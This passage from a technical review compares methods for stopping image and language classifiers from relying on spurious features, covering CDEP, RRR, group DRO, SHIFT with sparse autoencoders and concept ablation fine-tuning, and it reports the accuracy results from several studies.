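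Changing irrelevant features during training works less well when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues analyze a linear model with one useful but noisy feature and D spurious ones that each predict the answer exactly. When they add random noise to the spurious features during training, the useful feature gets a weight of K/(K + D), where 1/K is the variance of its own noise. With K = 10, the weight is 0.5 for ten spurious features and 0.1 for ninety. They therefore also tried combining such changes with RRR.

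### Correct and arbitrary masks

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods, including CDEP and RRR, on the skin photographs, the Decoy MNIST digits with planted squares, and Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothes with similar squares added. The table shows test accuracy for some of the methods. "Counterexamples" means adding altered copies of the training images to weaken the link between the square and the label.

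| Training | Digits | Clothes | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| No planted square | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

CDEP improved accuracy on both planted clues, but by less than RRR or counterexamples did. None of the six methods improved accuracy on the skin photographs. The test photographs may have contained the same clues as the training ones, in which case accuracy would be a poor measure of reliance.

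Friedrich and colleagues also ran a control with arbitrary masks, which mark the wrong parts of the image. If a penalty works by reducing reliance on the square, marking something else shouldn't help. RRR passed this test, gaining 19.9 percentage points on the digits with correct masks and 3.3 with arbitrary ones. CDEP gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones on the digits, and 18.4 and 12.2 on the clothes. Most of CDEP's improvement therefore didn't depend on marking the square. The penalty may have constrained the network more generally, in a way that happened to make the square less useful. This is the most serious evidence against the usual explanation of why CDEP works, although it comes from one set of experiments on simple images.

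In another experiment, the researchers trained a network for 50 passes through the data without any correction, then turned on a correction method. CDEP was one of two methods that failed to restore accuracy, so it may be better at preventing a network from learning a shortcut than at removing one it has already learned.

### Different heatmaps of the same network

Rieger and colleagues supported CDEP with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that locates important regions using the activations and gradients of a convolutional layer. After training with CDEP, the plasters received less attention in these maps. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three kinds of heatmap highlighted the spurious region of the skin photographs:

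| Heatmap | No correction | CDEP | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 33.2% | 25.5% | 16.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| LIME | 63.6% | 67.4% | 58.9% |

CDEP almost eliminated the network's reliance on the plasters according to Grad-CAM, but slightly increased it according to LIME. Both methods explain the same networks, so at most one can be a good measure of the change.

Each penalty generally had its largest effect on the kind of heatmap it used in training. On the digits, RRR reduced the score for input gradients from 23.1% to 0.0%, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Comparing the heatmaps can't show which one is right, but the network was as accurate as one trained without the planted square, so the zero was probably closer to the truth.

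### Accuracy for the worst-off group

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a spurious feature if the feature is usually helpful. Heo and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on the group of images that each network classified least accurately. They divided the skin photographs into cancers, harmless lesions with a plaster, and harmless lesions without one. They also used photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, where the spurious feature is the background, and a harder version of the digits, where the spurious feature fills half the image.

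The table includes group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. It requires a group label for each image, but not the location of the spurious feature.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| RRR | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
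| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Worst-case changes and RRR | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

CDEP helped only on the skin photographs. The leaf images are a particularly direct test of reliance on the background, because the researchers replaced the background of every test image with a single color. A network that had learned to ignore the background should have performed well on them. But CDEP's results on the leaves had a standard deviation of 24.7 points over three runs, so their average is unreliable.

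Heo and colleagues suggest that CDEP may have done poorly because they trained its networks from scratch. CDEP worked better when added to worst-case changes, raising accuracy for the worst group of digits from 51.4% to 64.2%.

The improvement on the skin photographs may not reflect less reliance on plasters. With CDEP, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 72.1% on harmless lesions without a plaster and from 96.5% to 98.9% on those with one, but fell from 79.6% to 62.2% on cancers. A network that classified more lesions as harmless would produce the same three changes.

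To measure reliance more directly, Heo and colleagues painted over the plasters in photographs of harmless lesions. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained on worst-case changes, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with guaranteed bounds. Both still relied on the plasters, although their accuracy for the worst group of skin photographs (64.4% and 64.2%) was higher than CDEP's (60.9%). CDEP wasn't included in the test with painted-over plasters.

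### Better heatmaps without better behavior

A November 2026 comparison by Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, suggests that the problem isn't specific to CDEP. They placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a colored square in the corner, a background that tended to match the label, and a color tint over the whole image. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with the shortcut matching the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

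Some of their methods penalized gradients that either highlighted anything outside the clothes or didn't match the clothes' outline. Another, called Sufficiency, added training images that showed the clothes without the background. All the methods used the same masks, so the comparison shows whether it is better to apply a mask to the explanation or to the image.

The gradient penalties increased the share of the attribution that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. The researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts. People usually don't have such images, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

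They then tested each network on images that contained only the clothes or only the shortcut. A network that no longer relies on the shortcut should do well on the clothes-only images and no better than chance on the shortcut-only images. Sufficiency moved the convolutional network toward this result most reliably. The gradient penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

The heatmaps could also become less accurate descriptions of the network. In one case, where the colored square matched the label 95% of the time, combining all the methods reduced reliance on the square and shifted the heatmaps strongly toward the clothes. But when the researchers altered the highlighted pixels, the heatmaps predicted the output's response less accurately than before. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanation had changed more than the network's behavior. They compare this to Goodhart's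 law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

These penalties used plain gradients, so the results don't show that CD scores would diverge from the model's behavior as much. CD's ability to score groups of features might help with some shortcuts, as in the ColorMNIST experiment, but Dembinsky and colleagues did not test this.

### What one has to know in advance

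Researchers can penalize a spurious feature only if they know about it, and penalizing one can lead a network to rely on another. While studying the skin photographs, Friedrich and colleagues found that a network trained to ignore the plasters was using the dark corners of some images instead.

One response is to tell the network what it should use. *Machine Learning from Explanations* argues that this is easier than listing every possible mistake. Friedrich and colleagues disagree, because it is often easier to recognize a plaster as irrelevant than to say exactly which features of a lesion indicate cancer. Rewarding attention to the right region also doesn't stop a network from using the wrong one as well. In their tests, such a method did well on the digits but failed on the clothes, with an accuracy of 58.2%, about the same as no correction.

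Someone also has to mark the feature, although the marks need not be complete. On the digits, CDEP gained 17.9 points with incomplete masks, almost as much as with correct ones. Counterexamples gained only 6.7 points, down from 20, because the incomplete masks left part of the square visible in the altered copies.

Finally, the feature has to be separate from the useful signal. Keeping only the clothes in an image removes a colored square but not a tint that covers the whole image. Sufficiency worked less reliably for tints, where the gradient penalties came closer to matching it.

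When the feature is known and separable, changing the data is usually a better first choice than penalizing an explanation. One can crop out the feature, replace it, or remove the affected images if enough others remain. Group DRO is an option when nobody can mark the feature but the data include examples where it doesn't match the label. If every training example follows the misleading pattern, group DRO has no counterexamples to use, and removing the affected examples would leave no data.

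### Removing features inside the model

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this last case. They trained a classifier to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the labels did not indicate that the task was about professions.

The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few recognizable features:

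x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a direction that stands for a feature, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present, b is a constant, and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to capture. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, using a version of integrated gradients, and keep the most important ones as a circuit.
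2. Have a person look at texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the prediction agreed with the person's gender, so 50% means the predictions were unrelated to gender.

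| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

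SHIFT also uses attributions, but only to decide which features a person should examine. It removes the features themselves, so training doesn't reward the network for lowering a score in some other way. The final column also measures behavior rather than another attribution. Further training could in principle have restored the network's reliance on gender, but that reliance fell slightly.

The method needs a good autoencoder. In this model, the autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and information about gender could remain in that unexplained part. A person must also recognize the spurious features, which is easier for gender than for an unfamiliar scientific variable.

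*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns SHIFT into an automated test of autoencoders. The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing features achieves:

S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For the professions in the table, this gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), more specialized autoencoders raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without further training. That experiment used gender labels to choose the features, so the gain may not be due entirely to the autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to find the circuit with fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT needs.

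### Keeping a concept out of training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and five colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept while a language model is learning a new task. If a direction v of length 1 represents the concept, removing it from an activation h gives

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. CAFT does this for one or more directions in both the forward and the backward pass. The model can't use those directions to fit the training data, so it has less opportunity to learn a solution that depends on them.

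*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested CAFT in nine experiments with five families of language models. Each model was trained on data that combined a desired behavior with an undesired one. In one experiment, the data contained bad advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general.

On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between keeping the desired behavior and suppressing the undesired one than the best alternatives. The leading method was the researchers' own. During training, it attaches a removable component that already produces the undesired behavior, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. The confidence intervals were wide, and the results varied a lot between experiments. The experiments also tested general behaviors rather than spurious inputs,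 so they are only indirect evidence about how well CAFT would work for something like gender in biographies.

CAFT shares a limitation with SHIFT. Removing one direction for gender won't stop a model from using gender if other directions carry the same information, for example through first names. Researchers therefore need to test the model's behavior even after a direct intervention.

### Testing a network after the penalty

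Once training has lowered an attribution score, the low score is no longer independent evidence that the network ignores the feature. A score near zero may be a reasonable sign of this before training, but the penalty favors any network with a low score, including one that still uses the feature in a way the score misses. Dembinsky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people manipulated explanations without a matching change in the model's behavior.

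A different attribution method is a somewhat better check if it works on a different principle. In the 2026 experiments, penalties on gradients also improved heatmaps from integrated gradients, but had much less effect on those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore little extra evidence that the network relies less on a feature. Attributions can still help to find features that nobody penalized, such as the dark corners in the skin photographs.

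The better test is to change the feature and see whether the network's predictions change. For the skin classifier, one could paste plasters onto photographs of cancers and count how many the network classifies as harmless, or paint over the plasters on harmless lesions, as Heo and colleagues did. If the predictions stay the same in both tests, the network probably ignores plasters. If they change while the CD score stays near zero, the penalty has reduced the score more than the network's reliance on plasters. The altered photographs should look realistic, and pasting in a patch of ordinary skin of the same size helps separate the effect of the plaster from the effect of editing.

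The photographs in this test should not be used for training or for choosing the strength of the penalty, because the network would then be tuned to the test. Training a second network with arbitrary masks is also useful. If that network improves as much as the first, as nearly happened with CDEP on the digits, the improvement doesn't come from specifying which features to ignore.
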